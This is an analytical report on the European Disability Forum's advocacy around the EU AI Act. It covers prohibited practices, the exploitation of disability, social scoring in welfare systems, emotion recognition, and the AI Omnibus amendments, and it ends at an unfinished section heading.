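# The European Disability Forum on the EU AI Act's Prohibitions, Biometrics and Emotion Recognition

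## The European Disability Forum and what it asked the AI Act to ban

The European Disability Forum (EDF) is an independent non-governmental organisation in Brussels that brings together organisations of disabled people from across Europe. Disabled people and their families run it, and it advocates for the rights of some 100 million Europeans. Since 2021 it has tried to influence the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, which the European Commission proposed in April of that year and which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Much of EDF's effort went into accessibility, meaning that disabled people can operate an AI system and read its instructions. It also pressed for stronger data protection, ways to complain and seek redress, and a say in AI policy for disability organisations. EDF asked the EU to ban far more uses of AI than the law now does.

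EDF bases its case on the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (CRPD). The EU and all its member states are parties to the Convention, according to the European Parliament's *Understanding EU policies for people with disabilities* (2021), so it already bound the institutions that wrote the AI Act. EDF's *Disability perspective on Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (November 2021), the fullest statement of its position, cites the Convention's articles on equality (Article 5), accessibility (Article 9) and privacy (Article 22), along with the rights to education, health and work. These articles don't mention AI or settle whether a government should ban a discriminatory technology or regulate it, so the argument that the Convention supports a ban is EDF's own.

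### Banned uses and high-risk uses

The AI Act sorts AI systems by the risk they pose, and the European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists four levels. The highest level consists of the practices prohibited by Article 5, which bans the sale and use of such systems in the EU, though most of the bans have conditions or exceptions. The second level is high-risk systems, which the Act allows if the people who make and use them meet strict requirements. Most of the high-risk uses that concern EDF appear in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. The third level carries only disclosure duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot. All other systems face few or no obligations.

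The difference between the top two levels matters a great deal to disabled people. Suppose an employer asks a job applicant with a speech impairment to sit a video interview that software then scores. Under a ban, the employer could not use the software, and the applicant would not have to prove anything about its effect on her. As a high-risk system, the software is lawful. EDF explains in *The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* that the provider, the company that develops the software, must make it accessible and enter it in an EU database. The employer, as deployer, also has duties. But the software still scores her, and someone has to notice if it lowers her score because of the way she speaks.

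The high-risk label also has gaps. *A briefing explaining the AI omnibus deal*, EDF's June 2026 guide for disability organisations, describes how a provider may declare that an Annex III system is not high-risk if it only does preparatory work, such as sorting applications before a human decides. The provider must still register the system, though with less detail than the original Act required. Only the authorities can consult the register's entries on policing and migration.

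### The demand of November 2021

EDF wanted the EU to move most of the high-risk uses in Annex III to Article 5, which lists prohibited practices. The bans would have covered biometric identification and categorisation, systems that determine access to education, jobs, and essential services and benefits, and most uses of AI by the police and by migration, asylum and border authorities. These uses fall under six of Annex III's eight areas. The other two, critical infrastructure and the courts, would have stayed high-risk, even though EDF counted the administration of justice among the areas where the risk to disabled people was already disproportionately high. EDF separately asked for a ban on emotion recognition.

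EDF accepted five exceptions. Authorities could still use AI to set priorities when dispatching emergency services, to detect deepfakes, to assess the reliability of evidence, to check travel documents, and to help officials examine migration and asylum applications and related complaints. The 2021 paper lists these only by point number and gives no reasons for them. EDF's Board of Directors spelled them out when it repeated the demand on 1 April 2023, in the *Resolution on the EU Artificial intelligence Act* (2023). The last exception fits poorly with the others, because a system that helps an official examine an asylum claim may affect the outcome as much as the risk profiling that EDF wanted to ban.

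EDF collected cases to support its demands. The Austrian public employment service had an algorithm that gave women, disabled people and people over 30 lower scores when matching them with vacancies. After Estonia reformed its disability support, automated systems reassessed people's capacity to work, and some reportedly lost benefits because their health data were incomplete and nobody interviewed them. EDF also pointed to a clause in the proposal that would have let border authorities use AI to assess whether a person posed a "health risk".

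These cases make the danger plausible, and the Estonian one is close to what Annex III covers, but they are weaker as an argument for prohibition. EDF introduced them as examples that "have occurred or can occur" and gave no figures on how often such systems go wrong. On EDF's own account, the Estonian failure came from missing data and missing interviews, which rules for high-risk systems could in principle correct. In the *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the Commission reserves Article 5 for practices that violate fundamental rights "by their inherent nature". Software that ranks job applicants can discriminate, but it is hard to argue that it does so by its inherent nature.

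EDF's better reply is that rules are hard to enforce when job candidates often do not know that an algorithm has assessed them and so cannot complain. EDF quoted a 2019 report by the AI Now Institute, a research institute in New York, which described the same problem in the United States. Applicants who are harmed there lack the information to sue, and employers have no incentive to share it. The proposal also let providers check most high-risk systems themselves, although they have a commercial interest in passing them. Rules against discrimination will do little if nobody can see it, so a ban starts to look more practical.

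### Gaps in existing law

The Commission's proposal relied on existing EU law to protect individuals. EDF responded that much of this law does not adequately protect disabled people from harm by AI. It criticized the product safety and liability rules, which lawmakers had written without AI in mind, and identified two gaps affecting discrimination and privacy.

EDF argued that EU equality legislation protects disabled people from discrimination only in employment and occupation, through Directive 2000/78/EC. This is right in substance. The Directive covers work and vocational training but expressly excludes payments from state social security schemes, so it does not help someone who wrongly loses a disability benefit because of an algorithm. Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits disability discrimination in general terms, but the Charter binds only EU institutions and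 member states when they implement EU law. Some national laws go further. EDF wrongly wrote in a footnote that the Directive would not protect a disabled person on grounds of sexual orientation. The Directive names sexual orientation as a protected ground, though not gender identity or sex characteristics.

The gap therefore exists for benefits, insurance and most services, but it does not explain why EDF wanted to ban AI in recruitment, where the Directive already applies. The case for that ban depends only on the enforcement problem.

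The other gap concerns data protection. EDF wrote that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not require consent before an organisation processes the data of people who are "physically or legally incapable of giving consent". Many people with intellectual or psychosocial disabilities live under guardianship, which can take away their legal capacity, and EDF concluded that they could not object when an AI system used their data. EDF overstated the clause, which it cited as Article 9.1(c) but is actually Article 9(2)(c). The clause permits the use of sensitive data only where necessary to protect someone's vital interests, typically when a patient is unconscious in an emergency room. It does not give employers or welfare offices a general right to process the data of people under guardianship.

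Guardianship law gives EDF's worry a firmer basis. Where national law lets a guardian make a person's decisions, the guardian may consent for them, and their own refusal may have no legal effect. This is a serious problem, but it arises with any use of data, and banning particular AI systems would solve only a small part of it.

EU lawmakers have since created a broader exception to the consent requirement than the one EDF complained about. The AI Omnibus, a 2026 regulation that amends the AI Act, adds Article 4a, which lets providers and deployers process sensitive data, including data on disability, to detect and correct bias. They may do this only when it is strictly necessary and other data would not be enough, and they must delete the data afterwards. EDF objected that companies and public bodies would in practice decide for themselves whether they had met these conditions.

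### From the joint statement to the final Act

EDF also worked in a coalition whose demands differed from its own. On 30 November 2021, 115 civil society organisations issued a joint statement that EDF had drafted with nine others, including European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups. According to EDF's summary, *Civil society and EDF call on the EU to put fundamental rights* (2021), the signatories called for full bans on social scoring, remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces, emotion recognition, discriminatory biometric categorisation, "AI physiognomy" (reading character from the face or body), crime prediction, and risk profiling in migration. Judging by the summary, EDF asked for more than the coalition did on recruitment, education and welfare benefits, which are absent from the list of bans.

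The European Parliament adopted its negotiating position on 14 June 2023. EDF's response, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, dealt first with accessibility, which Parliament had required only for high-risk systems. EDF welcomed a full ban on remote biometric recognition but was "gravely concerned" that Parliament had not banned profiling and risk assessment in asylum, migration and border management. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, reached an informal deal on 9 December 2023, according to European Sources Online, and signed the Act on 13 June 2024. In *AI Act agreement*, EDF called the deal a "partial win on accessibility". Its president, Yannis Vardakastanis, called on the EU to close the remaining human rights gap with future initiatives.

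The first eight prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025. Some of them cover areas on EDF's list, including certain predictions of individual offending, emotion recognition at work and in education, some biometric categorisation, and live biometric identification by police in public spaces. Each of these bans has limits. Most of the uses in Annex III remained high-risk, as the Commission had proposed. Companies and authorities may therefore use AI for recruitment, exam scoring, credit scoring and helping to decide who gets public benefits if they follow the rules for high-risk systems.

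### The AI Omnibus

Those rules do not apply yet. The AI Omnibus moved the start of the Annex III rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (full text in Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025 as a simplification measure, and Parliament approved it in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act* press release). The Council gave its final approval on 29 June (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), and the regulation entered into force on 27 July.

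The delay also has a lasting effect, because high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The 2024 Act contained the same exemption with an earlier cut-off. A recruitment tool that a private employer installs in autumn 2027 could now escape the high-risk rules for as long as its maker does not change the design significantly. The exemption does not extend to Article 5, so a ban would have applied to both old and new systems. EDF criticised the delay because AI can continue to influence decisions about jobs, benefits and education without the protections the Act had promised.

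The Omnibus also added a ban to Article 5, which has applied since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual or intimate material of an identifiable person without their consent. A provider breaks the ban if the system is meant to produce such material, or if such material is a foreseeable result and the provider has not built in adequate safeguards. A deployer breaks it by using the system to produce such material. The Commission counts this as the ninth prohibited practice.

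EDF's June 2026 article, *6 ways the AI Omnibus weakens protections for persons with disabilities*, welcomed the new ban but argued that a substantive prohibition needed a more focused legislative process, with time for consultation and careful drafting. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) likewise complains of "a very rushed way" of adding prohibitions. The objection is consistent with EDF's dislike of the Omnibus as a whole, but slightly odd given that EDF had wanted a longer Article 5 for five years. These appear to be EDF's latest comments on the bans. Its October 2026 *Policy Paper on Assistive Technology in the EU* is about how member states provide and finance assistive technology.

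### How the list of bans can change

Article 112 of the Act requires the Commission to assess once a year whether the bans in Article 5 and the list in Annex III need amending. The Commission can add a use to Annex III by a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. But it can add a ban only by proposing new legislation, which both institutions must adopt.

The Commission missed the August 2025 deadline for its first review, as the journalist Luca Bertuzzi reported in *AI Act's bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April* (2026). It completed the review on 20 May 2026 and set two conditions for a new ban. First, a new or emerging practice that Article 5 does not cover must undermine EU values or fundamental rights. Second, other EU law must not already fill that gap. EDF's point about equality law is relevant to the second condition. The first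 is harder for it to meet, because recruitment software and automated benefit decisions are not new, and the Act already regulates both.

The Commission drew its evidence from member states, a public consultation with 547 responses, and 3,791 incidents in a database that the OECD compiles largely from media reports. Most of the member states it consulted saw no need for change. Just over 10% of respondents proposed further bans, but the Commission counted everyone who left the question blank as content with the existing list of bans. It found one potential gap, sexual deepfakes and child abuse material, which Parliament and the Council had already agreed on 7 May to close through the Omnibus.

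Several respondents asked for a ban on emotion recognition in sensitive settings such as migration. The Commission saw no immediate need for one, citing a lack of empirical evidence that high-risk classification fails to protect fundamental rights, and marked the subject for further monitoring. It also judged that proposals to prohibit AI in migration management did not meet the threshold for a ban. It noted complaints that Annex III covers only life and health insurance and omits other types, including disability insurance, so some systems that directly concern disabled people may not count as high-risk.

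The Commission's demand for evidence is reasonable, but nobody can yet show whether the high-risk rules work, because they have never applied. The next review is due in 2026, at least a year before the rules start to apply.

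## Exploiting a person's disability, and social scoring

Article 5(1)(b) is the only ban in the AI Act that mentions disability. It covers AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation and so distort their behaviour in a harmful way. The ban on social scoring in Article 5(1)(c) protects everyone, but it matters most to people whose income depends on a public authority's assessment of them, including many disabled people.

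### How the wording changed

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 listed "physical or mental disability" seven months before EDF set out its position. The MEP Christine Anderson tried to alter the original clause in *5 Amendments of Christine ANDERSON related to 2021/0106(COD)*. That clause was narrower than the final one in most respects.

| | Proposal, April 2021 | Coalition's demand, November 2021 | Final Act |
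|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the vulnerability | Age, physical or mental disability | Any sensitive or protected characteristic | Age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation |
| Link to behaviour | Exploitation "in order to" distort behaviour | No change requested | Distortion is the objective or the effect |
| Harm | Physical or psychological | No harm threshold | Significant harm, including financial harm |

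The request for a longer list came from *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights* (2021), a joint statement by 114 civil society organisations, which EDF helped to draft. The signatories wanted the clause to protect people on grounds such as health, gender, ethnic origin, sexual orientation, migration status, and social or economic status. EDF's own paper of the same month, the *Position Paper on the European Commission Proposal for Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), does not include this clause among its main recommendations. EDF therefore shares credit for the demand with its coalition partners, but cannot claim any for the mention of disability.

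Lawmakers accepted part of the longer list. The coalition had also argued that nobody should have to prove further harm from manipulation, because the damage to a person's autonomy is harm enough. The Act instead made the test stricter by requiring "significant" harm, but it also began to count harms that are neither physical nor psychological. Under the 2021 wording, someone whom a chatbot persuaded to make a ruinous purchase would have had no case unless it also affected her physical or mental health.

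### What counts as exploitation

The ban applies only if a provider or deployer sells the AI system, puts it into service or uses it. The system must also exploit one of the listed vulnerabilities and thereby materially distort someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Noori (2025) stresses in the EDF toolkit, *A guide to monitor implementation in your country*, that all these conditions must be met and that a causal link must connect the exploitation, the behaviour and the harm.

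The toolkit relies heavily on the *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *Prohibited practices* that the guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. National authorities will probably still start from the guidelines.

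The ban does not require proof that the developer intended to manipulate anyone. It is enough that the system has that effect, and a chatbot can learn manipulative techniques from its training data without anyone intending it. The system must still exploit the vulnerability, so Noori goes slightly too far in concluding that the outcome is what counts. The Commission gives the example of a system that accidentally disadvantages poor people because its training data were biased. Such a system does not automatically break the ban, but it may if the provider knows about the unlawful discrimination and the serious harm likely to follow, and does nothing.

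The same reasoning explains why an inaccessible interface is not exploitation. The Commission considers that an app a blind person cannot operate does not target her blindness, and the toolkit accepts this. Suppose her screen reader cannot find the cancel button in an AI shopping app, so she keeps paying for a subscription she does not want. The ban would not normally help her. If the company learned of the problem and left it unfixed to keep the income, one could argue, by analogy with known bias, that it had begun to exploit her. The guidelines do not take the analogy that far, and accessibility law is the more obvious remedy.

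Article 5(1)(a) more generally prohibits AI systems that distort anyone's behaviour through subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the techniques appreciably impair the person's ability to make an informed decision. Article 5(1)(b) requires neither a particular technique nor proof of that impairment. The Commission explains that this is because the listed vulnerabilities already reduce people's capacity to decide.

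Noori expects the general ban in Article 5(1)(a) to be the main protection for disabled people in many cases. A wheelchair user, for example, is not necessarily easier to deceive than anyone else, so the general ban would usually apply to her. Article 5(1)(b) is meant to protect people such as someone with an intellectual disability, who may find manipulation hard to recognise even after learning how it works. If both bans could apply, the Commission looks at the dominant aspect. A system that targets disabled people falls under Article 5(1)(b), while a trick that works on everybody falls under Article 5(1)(a), even if the victim's disability makes the harm more serious.

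The contrast is useful, but it treats vulnerability only as difficulty understanding. The Commission's definition also includes emotional and physical susceptibility. A wheelchair user may see through a sales pitch and still give in because she depends on the device that delivers it.

### The home voice assistant

EDF's best-known example, from its online guide to the Act, involves this kind of dependence. Someone with limited mobility uses a voice assistant such as Alexa to close the door, switch on the lights and order goods. The assistant recommends premium services or home automation products that she does not need, or more expensive versions than she needs. Because she talks to it every day, it has a lot of data from which to infer her health, goals and fears. EDF presents the case under Article 5(1)(b), but the example leaves out facts that would determine whether the ban applies.

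The company sells the assistant in the EU, so it has placed an AI system on the market. Whether the assistant exploits a disability is less certain. If it makes the same offers to every customer, it advertises to a disabled person without using her disability. It would be using her disability if it inferred that she cannot reach the door herself and offered her a second door motor whenever she sounded worried about getting locked in.

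The system must also materially distort her behaviour. The Act does not prohibit ordinary advertising, and a recommendation that she can turn down with one word is just persuasion. An assistant that hid cheaper products, or repeated warnings about a breakdown until she placed an order, would be more likely to be prohibited. She would not have to prove that she misunderstood the offer, and an authority would not have to wait until she bought something, as long as the system was likely to distort her behaviour materially.

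Significant harm is the hardest condition to meet. Financial loss counts, but the Commission does not set an amount. It considers how severe and lasting the harm is, whether it can be reversed, whether it accumulates, and how vulnerable the person is. A loss that most people could absorb may be significant for a disabled person. If the assistant sells her a subscription that costs €10 a month more than the one she needs, she loses €120 a year, which is probably too little even on a low income. Spending all her savings on a €4,000 door system that she cannot return might well be enough.

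Small losses to many people also cannot simply be added together. The Commission considers the number of people affected, but it also expects the effect on each individual to be material and significant. A company could overcharge 100,000 disabled customers by €10 a month and earn €12 million a year without clearly breaking the ban.

By EDF's account, Article 5 probably doesn't prohibit the voice assistant. Consumer law offers a better way to challenge it, because the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits misleading and aggressive selling without requiring significant harm.

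The Commission's own example is much clearer. A therapeutic chatbot for people with mental disabilities (the toolkit says intellectual disabilities) exploits their limited intellectual capacities to sell them expensive medical products or nudge them into dangerous behaviour. The vulnerability directly affects their judgement, and they turned to the chatbot for help. The harm is also easier to establish because it is not only financial. In a similar example, the Commission expects that products sold on unrealistic promises will worsen the buyers' mental health as well as cost them money.

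Another of EDF's examples comes closer to this. In it, a health assistant exaggerates the risks of a chronic condition to sell unnecessary treatments or monitoring devices. Exaggeration can be deceptive, so Article 5(1)(a) might apply as well.

It is hard to predict how strictly authorities will read these conditions. A breach of Article 5 can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the Commission wants a narrow interpretation. Yet it also recommends a precautionary approach where harm to disabled people and other vulnerable groups is uncertain. All the examples so far are hypothetical, so the evidence for this ban is weaker than for the ban on social scoring, where EDF can point to systems that governments use.

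### Social scoring

The proposed ban on social scoring applied to public authorities. The 114 civil society organisations asked lawmakers to extend it to private actors and to delete the references to "trustworthiness" and a "single score", along with the condition that the scoring take place "over a certain period of time". Lawmakers made most of these changes but kept the time condition. The ban can now apply, for example, to an insurer that uses AI and unrelated spending data from a bank to set someone's life insurance premium.

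The final text prohibits social scoring when an AI system evaluates or classifies people over a period of time based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics, and the resulting score leads to worse treatment. The treatment must also either occur in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or be unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour.

The Commission interprets some of these conditions broadly. The characteristics include health, and they count even if the system infers or predicts them. An additional fraud inspection counts as worse treatment even if the person loses no money. The ban still applies when a caseworker is involved, provided the AI output plays a sufficiently important role.

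Noori applies the ban to a claim for disability benefits. An authority may use AI to assess the claimant's medical history and, where appropriate, social service files that show what help she has received. This use is high-risk but lawful. The authority breaks the ban if it reduces her entitlement because of a history of heavy drinking, which is irrelevant to her mobility and to whether she needs help with showering or using the toilet. The same history would be relevant if social services were trying to help her overcome alcohol dependency.

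This is a sensible line, but using irrelevant data is not enough to trigger the ban. A caseworker who reads the file without using AI and counts drinking against the claimant does not breach the AI Act, however unfair the decision. Relevance can also be harder to judge than the example suggests, because long-term drinking can damage the nerves and affect balance, and so may be relevant to a mobility assessment.

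In one of the Commission's examples of prohibited social scoring, a public labour agency scores unemployed people to decide who should receive employment support. The agency uses their age and education, which the Commission considers relevant, but also their marital status and health data on chronic diseases and addictions, which the Commission does not. The Commission compares this to a Polish system that the authorities abandoned after it was found unconstitutional.

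The Austrian employment algorithm that EDF criticised in 2021 also gave disabled people lower scores, so the social scoring ban might cover some of the systems that EDF wanted to move out of Annex III. But a rule against using health data could backfire, because a jobseeker with a chronic illness may want the agency to know about it so that she can get the extra support she needs.

Parents may also benefit from the ban. The Commission describes an agency that profiles families using data such as the parents' mental health, unemployment and behaviour in other contexts. The agency then removes children even when the parents have done little more than miss an occasional doctor's appointment. Parents with psychosocial disabilities would be particularly at risk from such a system.

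For people who claim benefits, the ban has a practical advantage over the high-risk rules, which do not start until December 2027. If a supervisory authority investigates, the provider and deployer must show that they use relevant data and that any worse treatment is justified. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain. A public body may not have to pay a fine, because each member state decides whether and to what extent its own authorities can be fined.

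### Welfare systems in Denmark, France and Serbia

The EDF toolkit lists several welfare systems that may come close to prohibited social scoring or are at least problematic high-risk uses. For Denmark, Noori relies on a report that Amnesty International published on 12 November 2024. Udbetaling Danmark, the Danish benefits authority, reportedly uses up to 60 algorithmic models to detect possible fraud and flag people for investigation. Amnesty obtained partial access to four of them. It warned of discrimination against disabled people, people on low incomes, migrants, refugees and racially marginalised groups, and described the scale of data processing as mass surveillance. Amnesty believes the system could count as social scoring, but the Danish authorities disagree.

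The answer depends on which data the models use. The Commission accepts that welfare agencies may look for fraud with lawfully collected data that are relevant to the benefit. They may not single people out because of their internet connection, their behaviour on social media or their spouse's ethnic origin. The Commission also describes a prohibited system, similar to the one in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, that sorted parents by criteria such as low income and dual nationality and drove many families into severe debt. Partial access to four of as many as 60 models is too little to show that the Danish system works in this way. But it gives a supervisory authority good reason to investigate, since Udbetaling Danmark would then have to justify the data it uses. In October 2025 Noori reported neither an investigation nor a court ruling.

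Some of the most troubling Danish testimony describes scrutiny by people, which a ban on AI systems would not stop. One woman found it humiliating that a social worker stayed in her home, even while she showered, to measure how much assistance she needed. A Danish disability organisation reported that some people felt the constant scrutiny was "eating away" at them.

According to Noori, fourteen organisations, including APF France handicap and Amnesty International, have gone to court over the risk-scoring algorithm used by France's national family benefits fund, CNAF. They argue that it treats disabled people, single parents, women and people in poverty as objects of suspicion. Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, obtained parts of the algorithm through freedom of information requests. Its analysis suggests that having a disability and having a job can each push someone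 over the threshold for further investigation.

This is better evidence than Amnesty has for Denmark, because it identifies disability as a factor in the score. Proving social scoring would still be difficult. A benefits fund often has good reason to know that a claimant is disabled, so the data may come from a related context. The stronger argument is that the suspicion is unjustified, since disability is not a sign of dishonesty. The fund could reply that some claims are more complicated and more often contain mistakes, and a court would have to decide whether that justifies extra checks.

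The case may not settle this question, because the organisations had gone to court by October 2024, before the social scoring ban applied, and their complaint is about discriminatory criteria. Noori, writing a year later, recorded no judgment.

Serbia is not an EU member, so the AI Act does not govern how its welfare offices treat people there. The same is true of the United Kingdom, where the toolkit describes police sharing footage of disabled protesters with the benefits authorities. Serbia's Social Card registry combines personal data from several government databases, partly automates decisions on who qualifies for social assistance, and flags cases for a social worker to review. Amnesty found in December 2023 that people had lost assistance because their data were wrong or misclassified, and that this particularly harmed Roma and disabled people. Many social workers deferred to the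 system even when they knew the data were incorrect. The toolkit does not give the number of people who lost assistance.

The social scoring ban would fit this case poorly even if Serbia were in the EU. A registry that only compares records might not meet the Act's definition of an AI system. Income and assets are also relevant to social assistance, and the problem was that the registry's data on them was often wrong. The high-risk rules on data quality and human oversight address what went wrong in Serbia more directly.

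## Emotion recognition

Emotion recognition software infers how people feel, or what they intend, from biometric data such as their face, voice or movements. Companies sell it for market research, advertising and online teaching, and some employers use it to monitor staff. EDF wanted the EU to ban its use by public authorities and private entities. The formal demand in EDF's 2021 paper makes one exception, for well-specified research whose subjects give informed consent and can object. EDF's coalition called for a similar ban.

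EDF's position on assistive uses is less clear. The body of the 2021 paper supports letting individuals use emotion recognition as an assistive technology, which could help an autistic person work out how a colleague feels, but the formal demand a few lines later omits this exception. The Board's resolution of April 2023 repeats the demand but adds that assistive emotion recognition should meet the same safeguards as research, which makes sense only if assistive use stays legal.

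One can reconcile the texts, because someone who uses an app for herself is neither an authority nor a company. But Article 5 also covers sales, so a ban drafted from the 2021 demand alone could have taken the app off the market. The 2023 wording avoids that problem but creates one about consent. In research, the people whose emotions the software reads are the ones who consent, but EDF does not explain how a blind user of an assistive tool would get informed consent from each colleague, shop assistant and stranger on the bus.

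### Two arguments for a ban

EDF argued in 2021 that there was "no scientific evidence" for claims that AI can recognise emotions. It added that even accurate emotion recognition would be very intrusive and would leave people vulnerable to authorities and companies.

The first argument weakens as the software improves, while the second grows stronger. Suppose an employee with depression keeps up a cheerful front at work. Poor software may miss her depression, as everyone else does, but accurate software would reveal to her manager what she has chosen to hide. In the EDF toolkit, Noori makes a similar point about AI in general, arguing that some uses are wrong even if developers remove the bias and the system assesses a disabled person accurately.

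The second argument, about intrusion, also fits better with EDF's tolerance of assistive tools. If software cannot read emotions at all, it will mislead an autistic user as much as an employer. But the autistic user chose the tool and can ignore it, while an employee cannot ignore what her employer concludes about her. Intrusion is therefore mainly a problem where one side has power over the other, and the argument for a ban is stronger in those settings.

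### How strong the evidence is

EDF's main sources on accuracy date from 2018 to 2021 and describe products that have since changed. EDF claimed that the technology lacks a scientific basis, citing a 2019 review by Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues. They examined more than 1,000 studies to see whether facial movements reveal anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise.

"Emotional Expressions Reconsidered" reaches a milder conclusion than EDF does. In the passage EDF quotes in a footnote, the paper finds that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. But expressions vary a great deal across cultures, situations and individuals, and a scowl often means something other than anger. Co-author Lisa Feldman Barrett has said that people scowl less than 30% of the time when they are angry.

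A face alone is therefore an unreliable guide to emotion. Better software cannot find information that the face does not contain, though a system that also used the person's words and situation might do better. Lawmakers accepted much of this criticism in Recital 44 of the AI Act, which expresses "serious concerns" about the science and names limited reliability as a key shortcoming.

Noori cites a three-page conference paper by Shaffer (2018), *Exploring the Performance of Facial Expression Recognition Technologies on Deaf Adults*, to show that disabled people fare worse. Signers use their faces for grammar as well as emotion. In American Sign Language, furrowed brows can mark a question such as "why did you do that?", and the shape of the mouth can turn "write" into "write carelessly". Noori says software has mistaken such signals for negative emotions like aggression.

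A master's thesis by Shaffer (2018), *A study of facial expression recognition technologies on deaf adults*, appears to report the same experiment in full. Shaffer photographed five Deaf signers, five hearing people who had learned to sign from Deaf parents, and five hearing people who did not sign. All 15 posed six emotions, and the ten signers also posed six grammatical expressions. Shaffer ran 750 photos through six commercial services, including Microsoft's.

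| | Faces detected | Posed emotions recognised | Grammar labelled as a negative emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaf signers | 75% | 44.4% | 59–90%, depending on the expression |
| Hearing signers | 89% | 42.0% | 78–86%, depending on the expression |
| Hearing non-signers | 97% | 33.9% | Not tested |

These figures support a narrower claim than Noori's. The services recognised the emotions of Deaf people better than those of hearing non-signers, perhaps because signers make stronger facial expressions. They did label grammatical facial expressions as emotions, but the method made this unavoidable. Shaffer counted whichever of six emotions a service rated most likely, so every detected face received one. Four of the six are negative, so random guessing would have produced a negative label 67% of the time.

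Among Deaf signers, only two of the six grammatical expressions clearly exceeded that level. "Happy" was the most common label for the other four, and "anger" was the most common label for just one expression. The negative pattern is clearer among the hearing signers.

Shaffer considers the sample too small for strong conclusions. The Deaf participants were also almost 30 years older on average than the others, and everyone posed for still photographs instead of signing in conversation. Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would retire the emotion feature of its service. The study is still useful because it explains how software that hasn't been trained on sign language mistakes grammatical facial expressions for emotions, but we can't use it to estimate how often today's products make this error.

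Autistic people may face a related problem. Observers recognise autistic adults' emotional expressions less accurately than those of non-autistic adults, and autistic observers do no better than others, which suggests that the expressions differ from one autistic person to the next. If so, adding autistic faces to the training data may help less than adding sign language, which has shared rules.

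Noori also relies on a December 2021 report by Gerard Quinn, then the UN Special Rapporteur on the rights of persons with disabilities. According to Noori, Quinn warned against facial and emotion recognition because of their high error rates with disabled people. Quinn drew on answers to a questionnaire sent to governments and other bodies, a method that can collect concerns and examples but cannot measure error rates. EDF summarizes the report in more balanced terms, writing that AI can be "a force for good" for disabled people, that its harms need to be addressed, and that more evidence is needed.

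The weakest evidence concerns HireVue, an American company whose software scores job applicants' video interviews. EDF wrote in 2021 that the system "was found to massively discriminate" against people with unusual facial expressions or voices, including deaf and blind people and stroke survivors. Noori repeated the claim in 2025, citing the AI Now Institute's 2019 report. Neither EDF document describes a test or gives the number of candidates the software marked down.

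HireVue announced in January 2021, ten months before EDF published its paper, that it had stopped analysing applicants' faces. It continued to analyse their speech, so the change did little for applicants with speech impairments. Software that rewards a typical voice will tend to penalise an atypical one, so the danger is plausible, but EDF should have presented it as a risk rather than a finding.

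### What Article 5(1)(f) bans

Article 5(1)(f) prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. It binds providers and deployers.

The article does not mention biometric data, but the Commission's guidelines limit the ban to systems that use such data, based on the Act's definition of emotion recognition. Biometric data include the face, voice, posture, heartbeat and typing rhythm. A company therefore may not infer that an employee is angry from the way she types, but it may infer this from what she writes, because the ban does not cover sentiment analysis of text.

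That exclusion matters to disabled people. Noori cites a 2021 study in which Venkit and Wilson examined software that rates how positive or negative a text is. The software scored "My neighbour is a tall person" as neutral (0.00) and "My neighbour is a blind person" as negative (−0.50). Noori worries that a hate speech filter could block blind people who write about their own lives. An employer who used similar software on staff messages could wrongly conclude that a blind employee was hostile, and Article 5(1)(f) would not prohibit this.

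The Commission interprets "emotions" broadly, so a company cannot escape the ban by calling anger an "attitude". But the ban does not cover detecting physical states such as pain and fatigue, or identifying that someone is sick. A haulage firm can therefore detect drowsy drivers. The ban also does not stop an employer from using a camera to spot that a worker is in pain, which may reveal a disability she has kept private. She would have to rely on data protection law instead.

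Systems may also record an expression without inferring an emotion from it. The Commission gives the example of a broadcaster that counts how often its newsreaders smile. This becomes emotion recognition only if the system concludes that they are happy. The distinction is logical, but it does little to help a newsreader with facial paralysis, whose count may be close to zero whatever she feels. If the broadcaster held this against her, she would have to seek a remedy under the EU's employment equality directive.

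Under the ban, "workplace" includes remote work, self-employment, volunteering, probationary periods and recruitment. An interview tool that inferred enthusiasm from a candidate's face would now be illegal. A tool that turned the candidate's voice into a suitability score without inferring an emotion or intention would probably remain a high-risk system rather than a banned one.

Schools, universities and vocational colleges may not use emotion recognition on students or applicants. A language app that reads emotions is legal if someone uses it at home by choice, but not if a school requires it. Exam software may follow a student's eyes to detect cheating as long as it does not infer anxiety or other emotions. One known problem Noori lists is that anti-cheating software flags disabled students, and this ban mostly does not solve it.

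Article 5(1)(f) does not protect customers. A call centre may not track its employees' anger but may track its callers' anger, for instance to help staff deal with difficult conversations. A caller whose speech impairment makes her sound impatient could get worse service as a result. Such a system is high-risk, and the bans on manipulation and exploitation cover it only if it meets their stricter conditions.

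### Medical, safety and assistive uses

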